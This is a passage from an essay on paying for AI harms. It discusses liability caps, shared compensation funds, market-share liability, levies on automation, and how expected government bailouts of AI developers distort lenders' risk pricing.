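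The law caps liability at this total. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can do. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. If an accident of that size happened in the United States, Congress would have to decide who paid for the losses above the cap.

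Weil rejects the model for AI because of this limit. He argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe, so it matters less that operators don't bear the cost of the worst accidents. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so developers should bear as much of the cost of the worst AI accidents as possible. This is a strong objection to the limit but not to the shared fund, which could exist without it.

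The small number of AI developers is another obstacle. If six of them each promised $10 billion, the fund would total $60 billion, or 6% of the $1 trillion in the example. A serious AI accident might also frighten customers and investors away from all six when the payments were due. Electricity companies face less of this risk because most can keep selling power from other sources.

A fund would need rules on which harms qualify. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity should get. Nuclear schemes set time limits for claims, and a similar limit for AI would shut out anyone whose harm built up slowly, such as students who lost the habit of thinking for themselves over ten years.

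### When nobody can trace the cause

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that responsibility cannot always be properly assigned to individual parties when people and AI agents act together. They set four conditions for assigning it. A responsible party must have contributed to the outcome, and it must not answer for more than it could have predicted. At least one party must bear a substantial share, and the shares must add up to the whole. They prove that no scheme for holding individual parties responsible can meet all four conditions once the AI agents are autonomous enough and the agents and people influence each other.

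The proof applies to their model, and they checked it on 3,000 artificial cases. It also depends on a tension that exists without AI. If nobody could have predicted a harm, either someone must answer for more than they could predict, or part of the responsibility belongs to no one. Strict liability resolves this by dropping the condition about prediction, so the owner of the tiger pays even if no one could have foreseen the attack.

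Tibebu and Shemtaga mention joint and several liability as a precedent for sharing responsibility. It lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of several parties that caused the same harm. In the earlier example of the hospital whose AI agent ordered too little medicine, patients could claim full compensation from the developer, which could then seek contributions from the software firm and the catalogue company. The rule is useful when a few companies were clearly involved but no one can separate their shares of the responsibility.

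Courts have occasionally gone further. In 1980 the California Supreme Court heard the case of a woman whose mother had taken a harmful drug in pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and she could not tell which one had made her mother's pills, so the court let her claim damages from the makers according to their share of the market. Twenty suppliers of homework AI could share liability in the same way, but students would first have to prove that AI had weakened their reasoning. That would be harder than dividing the liability, because the evidence would come from comparing thousands of students, and no single student could show how well she would have reasoned without AI.

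A levy requires an estimate of the total harm, but no individual claimant. In the example of the 1,000 firms, each gains $10 million by automating and costs society $50 million in lost influence. A $50 million levy on each firm that automates would turn its gain into a loss of about $40 million, so the firm would stop automating without anyone having to show that its decision was decisive. Liability could hardly achieve this, since no court awards damages for a small loss of influence over society. The levy's weakness is that nobody knows whether the right figure is $50 million or $5 million, and at $5 million every firm would pay and keep automating.

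A fund can compensate victims when the culprit has disappeared, such as people defrauded by someone using a cloned voice. But if every developer pays the same fee into the fund for each use of its models, a careful developer pays as much as a careless one, so the fee would do little to prevent harm. To reward caution, the fee has to vary with risk, which again requires measuring that risk.

Weil acknowledges that liability can't deal with every harm. In his example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI hurries in response and releases a system that hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay, although its decision made the race more dangerous. He also excludes political disinformation, and suggests direct regulation for at least some of these cases.

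### The expectation of a rescue

Companies and their lenders take less care if they expect the government to save them, an effect that Trout calls "charity hazard". Suppose a developer borrows $50 billion and has a 2% chance each year of failing, in which case its lenders would lose half. They should charge an extra

0.02 × $25 billion = $500 million

a year for the risk. If they believe that the government would rescue the developer in four cases out of five, they need only $100 million. If the chance of failure doubles, the fair charge rises to $1 billion but the actual one only to $200 million. The expected rescue is then worth $800 million a year to the developer instead of $400 million, so it gains more from the expectation as it becomes more dangerous.

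In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could provide a "backstop" for the borrowing that pays for AI chips, but withdrew the remark almost immediately. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout because other developers would replace any that failed. But Altman had also told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to end up as the "insurer of last resort" for AI because its economic effects would be so large.

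Sacks's statement is believable as long as customers can easily switch to another developer, but becomes less so as hospitals, banks and government offices build their work around one company's models. The US government rescued AIG because other firms depended on it in a similar way.

A government can charge for a guarantee in advance, as the first part of Acharya and colleagues' tax does, but then it has to admit that the guarantee exists. It could also plan to keep an essential model running under an administrator while the developer's shareholders and lenders took the losses. The rescue of AIG, by contrast, spared the banks that had bought its swaps. Lenders who expected to lose their money if the developer failed would have a reason to ask, before financing its next data centre, how it tests its models.
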